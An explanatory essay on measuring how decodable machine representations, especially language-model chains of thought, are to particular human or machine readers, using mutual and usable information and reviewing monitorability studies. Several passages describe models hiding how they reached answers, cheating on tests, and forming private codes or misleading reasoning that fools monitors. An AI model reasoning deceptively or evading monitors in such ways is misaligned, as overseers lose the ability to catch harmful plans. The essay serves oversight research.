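# Which human counts as the reader in decodability measurements

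## What a decodability measurement is and where the reader enters it

A decodability measurement estimates how much a person can learn about a machine's *private state* from a *representation* that people are meant to read. The private state is a goal, belief, plan or intermediate result that an observer cannot see directly. The representation may be a written explanation, a message symbol, a label for an internal component or a picture of a signal. Decodability is how much better a particular reader predicts the private state with the representation than without it.

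Much of the interest in such measurements comes from AI safety, where researchers hope to catch a system planning something harmful by reading its intermediate steps before it acts. A high score would support that hope, but the score depends on both the representation and the reader. Even with a very small machine, changing the reader can move the score from perfect to useless without any change to the machine.

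### Four plans and four symbols

For example, a delivery robot might follow one of four plans, each equally often: fetch a parcel, deliver it, recharge or wait. Before each move, it shows a circle, a square, a triangle or a star on a screen. The plan is the private state and the symbol is the representation. A codebook is the rule that pairs symbols with plans.

The symbols may not track the plans. In the experiments of *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), a sender program and a receiver program learned to solve a task together, with no supervision of their messages. After training, the messages carried little more than the minimum information the receiver needed, even when the sender had much more information available. A robot that learns only to deliver parcels might well show a circle all the time. Designers who want to read the plans therefore add something to the training.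 For instance, *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a "positive signalling" term to an agent's training loss, computed from how much its choice of message varies within each situation.

Behind many of these rewards stands a quantity called mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from observing another. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of codes that machines develop among themselves, describes its use as a measure of how well an agent's messages reflect its states and actions. With *S* for the plan and *M* for the symbol, the definition is

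I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the plan beforehand and H(S | M) is the uncertainty that remains once the symbol is known. Four equally likely plans amount to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. If each plan has its own symbol, the symbol settles the matter and the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If fetching and delivering share the circle while recharging and waiting share the square, one question stays open and the figure falls to 1 bit. A permanent circle gives zero. Two bits is also the most this robot could ever manage, because mutual information cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies, a bound that *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) uses to compare messages of different sizes.

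There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codebooks that give each plan its own symbol, and every one yields exactly two bits. The formula contains only the probabilities of plans and symbols, with no term for the reader. Suppose a visitor sees a triangle and has no idea which codebook the robot uses. The triangle means "fetch" in six of the codebooks, "deliver" in six, "recharge" in six and "wait" in six, so the visitor has one chance in four of naming the plan, the same as with a blank screen. An engineer with the codebook on a card names the plan every time, which is 75 percentage points better than guessing, while the visitor gains nothing from the same symbols.

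The point can also be put in the notation above. Write *C* for the codebook. For someone who knows it, I(S; M | C) is 2 bits. For someone to whom all 24 codebooks are equally likely, plan and symbol are statistically independent, and I(S; M) is 0. High mutual information therefore establishes that some reader could in principle recover the plan, and leaves entirely open whether any human can. (The part that a limited class of readers can get at has a measure of its own, usable information.)

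Researchers who train programs to communicate have found the same gap between machines. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the training loss into two parts. One vanishes when every message refers to a single input, and the other when the listener has fully adapted to the code, so a sender's messages can be unambiguous even if the listener interprets them badly. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) reports a more extreme case, in which the experimenters replaced the messages each agent received with random ones, so that no agent could use what its partner sent. The statistical link between an agent's own messages and its own actions did not change, which means that informative messages are not evidence that a listener is using them. The proposed explanation is that the network's internal layers already separate situations by intended action, so even an output layer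 with random parameters would tend to produce messages that correlate with what the agent does.

One could repair the measure by adding a reader. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does so by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from its messages and using its accuracy as the score. The classifier is a real reader, but it is a machine that has learned the code from examples, which makes it much more like the engineer than the visitor.

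### Chain of thought

The representation that researchers study most today is *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes while working towards its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

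A chain of thought is written in English, so anyone who reads English seems able to decode it. That is why it appeals to people who want to oversee models. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought present it as a way of interpreting the model, which they think is unwarranted. If the prompt includes a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. The sentences are still readable, but a reader who trusts them gets the wrong idea of how the model reached its answer.

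Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, relate the information measure to a monitor's accuracy. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *Y* a property of the output that the monitor wants to predict, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. For an ideal monitor, the gain in accuracy from reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt lies between 0 and √(2 I(Y; Z | X)). The gain is therefore zero when the chain of thought adds no information about *Y*, but added information does not guarantee a gain. A practical monitor can also fall short of the ideal for two reasons. It may misjudge which output follows from a given chain of thought, which the paper calls the information gap, or it may fail to recognise the property even when it sees the output, which the paper calls elicitation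 error. The visitor puzzling over the triangle has an information gap. An engineer who knows that the star means "fetch" but cannot tell whether the robot is allowed to fetch this parcel makes an elicitation error. A model that monitors its own chain of thought has no information gap by construction, but a person reading the same text may still have one.

Informative text comes naturally in English, but it is still worth rewarding because training shapes a chain of thought to help produce a good output, and a monitor then uses it for a different job. Training a model to reason briefly, for example, can remove steps that the monitor needs but the answer does not. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a model when its own chain of thought makes its output more probable than other chains of thought sampled for the same prompt do. The reward targets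 the output in general because nobody can list in advance every kind of misbehaviour that a monitor will have to spot.

They also use a toy case to show how little this fixes by itself. Suppose a chain of thought either describes cheating or reads as honest work, and the code that follows either cheats or does not. If the text always matches the code, and each case occurs half the time, the text carries one bit about the code. If the pairing is reversed, so that honest-looking text always precedes cheating code and cheating text precedes honest code, the text still carries one bit. But a person who believes the text gets every case wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Decodability can therefore be negative, and this is more likely with a familiar language than with a row of unknown shapes, because the reader already has a way to interpret the language and no reason to doubt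 it. Anwar and colleagues guard against such reversals by penalizing changes in the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, which discourages new private codes. The penalty ties the text to what it meant in the starting model, so it helps human readers only as far as they could understand that model's chains of thought.

### What researchers ask readers to do

Testing whether people can read a representation requires giving them a task. The three usual tasks are predicting the system's next output, answering questions about its state or reasoning, and rating how understandable the representation seems.

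Simulatability is how accurately people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Measuring it requires a baseline, since anyone who remembers Pythagoras' theorem can predict "30 cm" without reading the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore defines the score as the accuracy of a predictor given explanations to learn from, minus the accuracy of a predictor given none. Both predictors are trained models standing in for people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also used models in place of people, with three language models as predictors. Their predictions improved more with short explanations addressed to the user, which averaged about 135 words, than with raw chains of thought, which averaged about 722. The experiment did not test people, though they would probably also benefit more from the short explanations.

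Even when humans make the predictions, the prediction task can fail to test whether they have decoded the private state. The robot may turn left both when it fetches and when it delivers, so a reader can predict the turn without knowing which one it plans to do. Predicting today's behaviour also can't test whether a reader has decoded a goal that will affect behaviour only next month.

A decodability measurement can ask readers directly about the model's state or reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 online participants which earlier sentence in a chain of thought a later sentence depended on. They determined the correct answers by deleting an earlier sentence, having the model generate the later one again, and checking whether its meaning changed. Each question offered four candidates, one of them correct, and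 a hint showing how the later sentence would begin if the crucial one were missing. In one example, the problem concerns a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is a tempting choice. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random.

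That is a poor result, but it covers only one kind of question. A person who cannot tell which sentence caused which might still notice a sentence announcing a plan to cheat, and that would be enough for many purposes. The difficulty does not seem limited to online participants, though. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found two steps in a geometry solution that both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and both announce a check for errors. The first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Their judges were language models, and the capable ones identified steps like the second better than a simple baseline did, but well below what the data allowed. Every question task leaves out what nobody thought to ask and what nobody could check.

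Ratings are the easiest of the three to collect and the easiest to misread. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed four groups of 25 people different kinds of reasoning text for the same five questions and answers. On a five-point scale, raw text from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46 for the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model", and summaries of that text scored 4.55. Participants also rated how well they could anticipate the next steps, but the study did not ask them to predict any. The ratings measure how the texts felt to read, including how tiring they were (the raw text scored 4.65 for mental demand, against 2.87 for the summaries), which matters if people are to read such texts all day. They don't measure whether anyone understood the texts correctly, since a visitor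 who is certain but wrong that the triangle means "recharge" would still give the robot's screen five out of five.

There is some direct evidence that readers' ratings of their own understanding can differ from how well they actually understand. Levy and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected to do, and found no detectable relation between their answers and how well they did (rank correlation −0.087, p = 0.442). Agreement among readers was not a very good guide either. On half of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right about 40% of the time. The study covers school-level arithmetic and two models, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere.

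Whatever the task, a decodability score describes particular people working under particular conditions. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that monitorability depends on the monitor. A *reader specification* records these conditions in four parts. Expertise is what the reader already knows about the subject, such as the geometry behind the perimeter problem. Tools are whatever aids the reader may use, from a codebook on a card to a search function or another language model. Time is how long the reader may spend on each item. Training exposure is how much the reader has practised on this particular representation, with feedback, before the test.

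## Information that a particular reader can use

Mutual information is the same two bits for the visitor and the engineer because its formula has no term for the reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure that has one, called *predictive V-information*, or usable information. It is the reduction in prediction error, in bits, that a limited class of readers, V, can get from a representation.

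### The definition

In a guessing game, a reader sees either a representation X or a blank card, written ∅, and gives a probability to every possible private state Y. (For the delivery robot, X is the symbol and Y is the plan, written M and S above.) Someone then reveals the true state, and the reader receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability she gave it. The penalty is zero if she was certain of the true state, one bit if she gave it 50%, two bits at 25%, about 6.6 bits at 1%, and infinite if she ruled it out.

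A rule *f* specifies the forecast the reader makes for each representation and for the blank card, and f[X](Y) is the probability that the rule gives to the true state after the reader sees X. The *predictive family* V is the set of rules the reader can use. Xu and colleagues put one condition on V, called *optional ignorance*. For any forecast that a rule in V can produce, V must also contain a rule that makes that forecast whatever is on the card, so the reader can always ignore what she sees.

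The measure then takes three lines:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

E is the average over many rounds of the game, and "inf" is the lowest average that the rules in V reach or approach. So the first line is the best the family can do with a blank card, the second is the best it can do with the representation, and the third is the improvement. The improvement is never negative, because any forecast the family can make with the blank card is also available with the representation. The arrow is there because this quantity, unlike mutual information, can differ between the two directions. Scrambling a message with a public key is easy and unscrambling it without the private key is hard, so a reader with ordinary computing power may be able to predict the scrambled text from the original but not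 the original from the scrambled text.

Suppose V contains every possible function. For each representation, the forecast with the lowest average penalty is the true probability of each state given that representation, since any other forecast adds a penalty equal to its divergence from the truth, which is never negative. V includes this forecast, so both entropies equal Shannon's. Mutual information is therefore the usable information for a reader who knows every code and has unlimited computing power.

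### Why decryption helps

Applying a function t to a representation X cannot raise its mutual information with Y, a result known as the data processing inequality: I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). A reader who can compute any function gains nothing when someone else applies t, because she could apply it herself. A more limited reader may be unable to do so, and then someone else's processing can help her.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. A reader with unlimited computation could work out the opponent's plans from the messages, so the encrypted and plain text have the same mutual information with those plans. But if V contains only ordinary ways of reading language, the usable information in the encrypted text is roughly zero, and decryption increases it. Translation has the same effect. If a technician prints "fetch", "deliver", "recharge" or "wait"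 under the robot's symbol, the visitor's usable information rises from zero to two bits, while the mutual information stays at two bits.

Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, which is accurate because I_V goes up. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Because of that limit, if the screen always shows a circle, a translator who turns it into fluent sentences about the robot's intentions adds no usable information for anyone, however informative the sentences feel.

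A reader may also lack computing power, even if she knows exactly how the representation was produced. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Someone with the seed can reproduce every digit, but an observer without it who has a realistic amount of computing time can't tell a strong generator's output from random digits, even after reading the program. They also point out that language models learn English better from left to right than backwards, although reversing a text loses no information. A chain of thought printed backwards would presumably be harder for people to read too, although its mutual information with the model's answer would be unchanged.

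### The robot in bits

Suppose a robot has one fixed codebook and four equally common plans, and every reader knows that the plans are equally common. A reader who sees a blank card can do no better than forecast 25% for each plan, which gives a log loss of two bits. The forecasts below are the best that three hypothetical readers can make when they see the symbol.

| Reader | Forecast after seeing the symbol | Average penalty (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
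|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor without the codebook | 25% for each plan | 2 | 0 |
| Half-trained reader | 70% for the right plan, 10% for each other plan | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| Engineer with the codebook | 100% for the right plan | 0 | 2 |

The middle row is 2 + log₂ 0.7 ≈ 1.49. This is high for a reader who is only 70% sure because her favourite is the right plan every time. She knows the code but is less confident than she should be. Another reader might also be 70% sure each time but have a favourite that is right only seven times in ten. Her loss is 0.51 bits when she is right and 3.32 when she is wrong, or 1.36 on average, so she gains 0.64 bits.

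The score depends on how well the reader can predict the plan before seeing the symbol, as well as after. Suppose the engineer also has a battery gauge that tells her whether the plan is to recharge. Three times out of four it is not, and three equally likely plans remain, so her average penalty before seeing the symbol is ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits. The symbol can therefore add at most 1.19 bits for her, compared with 2 bits for an engineer who has the codebook but no gauge, even though both name the plan every time once they see the symbol. An expert can thus gain less from a representation than someone who knew less to begin with. This is a problem only if someone reads the score as a measure of how well the expert performs.

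Bits have a practical drawback with people, which is that the reader has to supply a full set of probabilities, and a single 0% in the wrong place makes the average penalty infinite. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, replace the penalty with any payoff u(y, c) for giving answer c when the truth is y. If we leave out whatever the reader knows in either case, their *generalised V-information* is

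I_V^u(X → Y) = sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X])] − sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d[∅])],

where d is a rule that turns what the reader sees into an answer and "sup" is the highest average payoff the rules reach or approach. If the answer is a forecast and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, this is ordinary usable information. If the payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the gain in accuracy. Measured that way, the half-trained reader gains as much as the engineer, 75 percentage points, since accuracy ignores her hesitation. The reader who is right seven times in ten gains 45 points.

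A payoff can also reflect how much a mistake matters. Someone with a stop button may care a great deal whether the robot is about to fetch the wrong parcel, but not whether it plans to recharge or wait.

### First sight and after training

The visitor scored zero because her family in the table contained only rules that ignore the symbol. But she could follow any of the 24 codebooks if somebody handed it to her, since each is just four pairings to remember. If we add those 24 rules to her family, her usable information is two bits, the same as the engineer's, even though nobody has taught her the code. This is because the "inf" in the formula selects the right codebook for her.

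Usable information is calculated using the best rule in V, so it describes a reader who has already learned whatever she is capable of learning, not someone meeting the code for the first time. This assumption matters most when we apply the measure to people. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an extreme example of the same problem, in which two systems have the same one bit of usable information relative to a shared family of rules. One makes no classification errors in use and the other is wrong half the time, because a system doesn't necessarily use a good rule just because the family contains one.

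Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, offer a way round this. They score the forecasts that a learner actually makes after seeing N examples, rather than the best forecasts it could ever make. Write q_N for the learner's forecasts at that point. The information the learner gets from the representation is then

D(N) = E[−log₂ q_N(Y)] − E[−log₂ q_N(Y | X)],

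with both averages taken over what really happens, whatever the learner believes. They prove that for a learner who updates by Bayes' rule, and under some technical conditions, D(N) approaches I_V(X → Y) as the number of examples grows without limit. So usable information is where the learning curve ends up, and I_V alone cannot tell us how long the curve takes to get there.

For the robot, we can calculate the whole curve of the visitor's gain against the number of lessons. Suppose she starts with all 24 codebooks equally likely, and each lesson shows her a new symbol and its plan. After one lesson she knows one symbol and has three possible plans for the other three, so her average penalty is ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits and her gain is 0.81 bits. After two lessons she knows two symbols and has two equally likely plans for each of the others, so her gain is 1.5 bits. The third lesson teaches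 her the third symbol, and she gets the fourth by elimination, which brings her gain to 2 bits. This assumes that she never forgets and reasons flawlessly, so a real visitor would need more lessons.

*First-sight decodability*, D(0), is what a particular reader gets from a representation before any practice with it. *Decodability after training*, D(N), is what the same reader gets after N practice items with feedback. A report of D(N) needs to state N and use a baseline that doesn't inflate the reader's score. If a reader starts out believing that the robot almost always waits, and gives that plan 97% and the others 1% each, her blank-card penalty is about 5 bits. Learning the code would then seem to give her 5 bits from a screen that carries 2. Telling readers how common each state is, or scoring them all against the best blank-card forecast, removes the problem.

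First-sight decodability can be negative, unlike usable information. Pimentel and Cotterell construct a learner who expects two unrelated quantities to match more often than chance. With four possible values, it assigns 40% to the matching one and 20% to each of the others, and looking raises its average surprisal by about 0.07 bits. A visitor who has memorised the wrong codebook does much worse. If she assigns 97% to a wrong plan and 1% to each of the other three, including the true one, her surprisal is 6.64 bits, which is 4.64 more than if she had seen a blank card. A person who believes a misleading chain of thought is in the same position. Optional ignorance rules out negative values by assuming that the reader would have known to ignore the misleading information.

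The amount of training data can also change which representation gives the most information. Pimentel and Cotterell trained small classifiers to identify grammatical relations from the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. With very few English examples, the large representations from BERT and its relatives gave negative information because the classifiers fitted chance patterns in the data, while fastText, an older and simpler representation, gave a positive amount. With plenty of examples, ALBERT, one of BERT's relatives, gave the most information.

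Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explain the effect with a cleaner example. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of certain switches are up, and the reader doesn't know which of 20 switches count. One display gives a hint that is right 90% of the time. The other shows the positions of all 20 switches. After ten examples the hint is far more useful, because the reader can barely do better than chance with the switch positions. Once she has slightly more than 20 examples, she can usually work out which switches count and be right every time, while the hint is still right 90% of the time. Whitney and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable level of error and then counting the examples a learner needs to reach it.

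I think it's worth measuring decodability both at first sight and after readers are trained. A company that plans to employ people to read a model's reasoning all day should care mostly about decodability after training. For a customer who sees one explanation and has to act on it, the relevant measure is decodability at first sight, even if decodability after training is high.

### Two readers, opposite rankings

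Suppose the robot's designers can offer one of two displays. The first is a plain summary, either "I am on a parcel job" or "I am not on a parcel job". The second is a line of formal notation that identifies the plan exactly. The lay reader understands English but not the notation, and the expert understands both. The usable information, in bits, is as follows.

| Display | Lay reader | Expert |
|---|---|---|
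| Plain summary | 1 | 1 |
| Formal notation | 0 | 2 |

The summary narrows four plans to two for any reader, which gives one bit of information. The notation gives the expert all two bits and the lay reader none. The summary is therefore more decodable for the lay reader and the notation for the expert, so the displays can't be ranked without specifying the reader. The expert still gets at least as much information as the lay reader from each display.

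Averaging over readers still leaves the ranking dependent on who is in the study. If a fraction p of the readers are experts, the summary averages 1 bit and the notation averages 2p bits, so which one scores higher depends on whether experts make up more than half of the readers. Mutual information gives a single ranking, and here it puts the notation first, but only because the unlimited reader it assumes ranks the two displays as the expert does. Showing both displays would give each reader her better score, though she would have more to read.

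Sometimes one display is at least as good as another for every reader. If the only question is whether the robot is about to handle a parcel, both readers go from 50% accuracy to 100% with the summary, but only the expert does with the notation. We can then call the summary the better display for that question without naming a reader. A claim that one representation is more decodable than another therefore needs either a named reader or an argument that the claim holds for every relevant reader.

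The table is invented, but machine readers have produced such a reversal in practice. In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) took brain scans, added small artificial lesions to some of them, and degraded all of them to imitate a weaker scanner. A neural network then restored the degraded images, which raised a standard index of similarity to the original scans from 0.43 to 0.89. Other networks of various sizes classified the images by whether a lesion was present. In one condition, networks with fewer than four processing modules did better with the restored images, while larger networks did better with the degraded ones. This is probably because restoration removed, along with the noise, some faint evidence that only the larger networks could use.

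Lu and colleagues computed usable information on the same images they had used for training, which could make large networks look better than they are. But the same crossover appeared in accuracy on images the networks had not seen, so it is probably real. It did not appear in a harder task with three categories, where the restored images did better at every network size. No radiologists took part, and whether lay people and experts show this reversal would need to be tested separately.

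### Whether people are a family of functions

One objection is that V is hard to specify for human readers. A neural network of a given design can compute a definite set of functions, but nobody can write down such a set for a person. People learn during the test, get tired, change their minds about what the task is and differ from one another.

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) treat people as a predictive family and state that human learners satisfy the definition. They wanted to know whether product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, had become more informative for AI shopping agents than for human buyers. Their human measure concerns what people could do collectively rather than what a typical person would do. To estimate it, they showed each respondent 20 listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents made a choice about each listing,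 such as whether to buy or pass, and then estimated how likely a guesser would be to predict that choice after seeing the listing and a few anonymous facts about the respondent. Among the 525 respondents who passed the checks, human-usable information changed by −0.015 bits from the earlier listings to the later ones (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014).

That is a reasonable way to look for a change over time, because a respondent's habit of estimating too high or too low partly cancels when we compare the two periods. It is weaker as a measurement of decodability, because nobody guessed people's choices and the calculation assumes that those choices were equally predictable without the listings in both periods. It also relies on people's judgement of what a reader could work out. I would not replace a test with that kind of judgement, because the arithmetic readers in the study by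 Levy and colleagues had no detectable insight into their own performance.

Specifying the reader more precisely answers part of the objection. A person who learns can use different rules on Friday than on Monday, so we should treat her as two readers with different training exposure. A time limit or a search tool also changes which rules she can use. A reader specification records these differences. It indicates which rules are available to a person, as a description of the architecture does for a network, though much more loosely.

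Other parts of the objection still hold. With networks, researchers can search for the best rule directly. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains that computing the measure takes only two trained models, one that sees the input and one that does not, though the result from a finite dataset can differ from the true value. Xu and colleagues bound that error, and their bound shrinks with more data and grows with the flexibility of the family. A person's flexibility has no obvious numerical value, and researchers cannot run an optimiser on people until the error stops falling. They can only teach people for a while and measure how well they do, which gives a point on the learning curve but not the best performance those people could reach.

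Optional ignorance is doubtful for people too. The visitor can ignore a triangle, but someone who has just read a confident English sentence may be unable to make the forecast she would have made without it. For human readers, it is therefore safer to measure D(N) directly and allow negative values than to assume that they can ignore the text.

"Humans" is a very large family of rules, and the formula uses the best rule in it. If V contains every rule that any person in the room can use, then a room of 99 visitors and one engineer has two bits of usable information about the robot's plan, while the average person in that room gains 0.02 bits. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures whether anyone present could read the robot, and the second measures how much a person picked at random would learn from it on average.

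## The reader assumed in current measurements of machine reasoning

All studies of machine reasoning assume a reader, but few fully state that reader's expertise, tools, time and training exposure. The reader can usually be inferred from the recruitment criteria, the instructions or the name of the scoring model. These readers differ greatly, which is one reason why some results sound reassuring and others alarming even when they concern the same models.

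### A language model rating on the user's behalf

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a test that developers could easily run on every new model. It scores a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two properties. Legibility is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer. For a question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a chain of thought that cites Pythagoras' theorem and does the arithmetic gets 4 on both. One that contains only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because the reader cannot see where the 25 came from. The full reasoning in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

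The scores come from an *autorater*, a language model prompted to score a representation in place of a human reader. Emmons and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate five models' chains of thought on difficult tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly, because a model tends to write confused text when a question is too hard for it, and they wanted to measure transparency rather than ability. As a share of the maximum, average legibility ranged from 97.3% (Qwen3 235B) to 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and average coverage from 95.3% (Qwen3 235B) to 99.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The scores were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rating, except that Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%.

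The researchers checked the autorater with damaged text. They first made several versions of one solution to a chemistry problem, some with flowery nonsense in place of explanations and others with steps missing. They revised the prompt until the scores matched their expectations, which is closer to tuning than to testing. They then automatically damaged a larger set of good chains of thought. Encoding the text, rewriting it in a fictional language or switching languages every few words lowered legibility to between 0% and 50%. Deleting paragraphs, or the most important step, lowered coverage but often left legibility high. These results show that the autorater can detect severe damage, but the researchers did not test whether people understood the texts that scored 4 on both legibility and coverage.

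### The user and the typical human

The paper describes the reader as the person who set the task, with that person's command of the language and, for coverage, that person's expertise. In the autorater's prompt, however, the reader for legibility is a "typical, unaided human". These are more or less the same person on ARC AGI, whose puzzles call for little special knowledge, but they differ on GPQA, where somebody who needs the answer to a graduate-level chemistry question is probably a chemist. If the chain of thought says that a bulky base removes the less hindered proton and so gives the kinetic enolate, a chemist would follow the step at once and could say whether it was right, while a typical human without a search engine would have no idea what it meant. The sentence should get 4 for legibility with the first reader and perhaps 1 with the second.

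Under the autorater prompt, legibility starts with grammar and vocabulary but also includes how understandable the reasoning is. Expertise therefore can't be left entirely to coverage, and the enolate sentence isn't legible just because anyone can see it is English. The two descriptions therefore conflict on hard questions, which Emmons and colleagues chose deliberately because a model may not need its chain of thought for easy ones.

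The results suggest that the autorater did not take "typical" literally, since legibility close to 100% on tests like these would then be very hard to explain. It more likely judged whether the text was fluent, in the right language and intelligible to somebody who knows the subject, or perhaps to Gemini. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge something similar about coverage, that the autorater's abilities determine which steps a text can skip. This matters a lot to anyone who wants to interpret 99% as a measure of how legible the reasoning is to people. It doesn't matter much for Emmons and colleagues' main purpose, which is to notice when a new training method makes a model's reasoning harder to read, because a developer can do that by using the same rater every time, whoever it resembles.

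### Whether a human reader gives a lower bound

Emmons and colleagues also argue that measuring monitorability for a human gives a lower bound on monitorability in general, because an advanced AI monitor might understand text that people cannot and should do at least as well. For example, the German solution scores 0 for a user who asked in English, but a monitor that reads German would still catch a plan written in it.

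The argument works for any monitor that can do everything the human can. In the terms of usable information, if the monitor's family of rules contains all of the human's, its lowest average penalty with the text is no higher than hers. (The bound applies to how well the monitor does with the text, and not to how much the text helps, because a capable monitor may already have guessed the misbehaviour from the prompt.)

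Many monitors can do less than a human, though. Having the best available model read every chain of thought is expensive, so developers have a reason to use small models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used two small models as readers, Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-1B with about one billion. They gave each small model a problem and the first part of a larger model's chain of thought, let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and checked its answer. They repeated this with longer and longer portions and called the average accuracy *transfer utility*.

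They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and GPQA science questions. For transfer utility, they used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so the small model's chance of solving a problem unaided is the same whichever model wrote the text and does not affect the ranking.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, with 81% of its answers correct, but it came eleventh for transfer utility. The Google DeepMind autorater had given its text 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The questions were partly different, but a likely explanation is that GPT-OSS-120B leaves out steps that Gemini can fill in and a small model cannot. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues overstate the pattern when they say in their abstract that the highest-performing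 models rank lowest, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were third and fourth for accuracy at about 70%, came first and third for transfer utility.

Phi-3-Mini also acted as a monitor, judging whether a chain of thought had reached a correct answer. In mathematics, when it flagged an answer as wrong, it was more often right if the text came from a model with high transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.90, for errors that the experimenters had inserted). On GPQA, this correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after controlling for the length of the text. The experimenters attribute this to missing knowledge, since checking graduate-level science requires facts that a small model does not have and cannot work out from the text. A chemist reading the enolate step already knows those facts. An expert human may therefore be able to monitor a text when a company's monitoring model cannot,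 and in that case the human score is not a lower bound for the model's score.

A simpler problem is that the scores for the "human" reader came from Gemini. If Gemini can follow text that people cannot, its scores may be too high even for the people they are supposed to describe, in which case they are not a safe lower bound for anyone.

Treating the small models' results as results about people would be just as risky. The ranking of the 12 models barely changed when Roytburg and colleagues swapped one small reader for the other, or for a model with seven billion parameters. But they say legibility for people could be different, and no people took part.

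### What people could do with the text

The participants of Levy and colleagues, who had to say which earlier sentence influenced a later one, were better qualified than the phrase "online participants" might suggest. All 80 were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They took a median of 44 seconds over each question. Individual scores still ranged only from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical background averaged 28% and the others 30%, and spending longer on a question made no detectable difference. (Whether people who study language models would do better is a separate matter.)

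Readers averaged 29%, but their accuracy differed greatly between the two models that wrote the texts. They got 37.8% right on text by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on text by Qwen3-32B, which is about five standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. With accuracy as the payoff, first-sight decodability was therefore about 13 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about minus 4 for Qwen3-32B. Each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, so a few tempting wrong answers may account for much of the low score on Qwen3-32B's text.

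Taking a vote helped a little, bringing accuracy to 40% on the questions where at least half of the readers agreed. (The abstract gives 42%, but there were 25 such questions, so ten right answers make 40% and eleven make 44%.)

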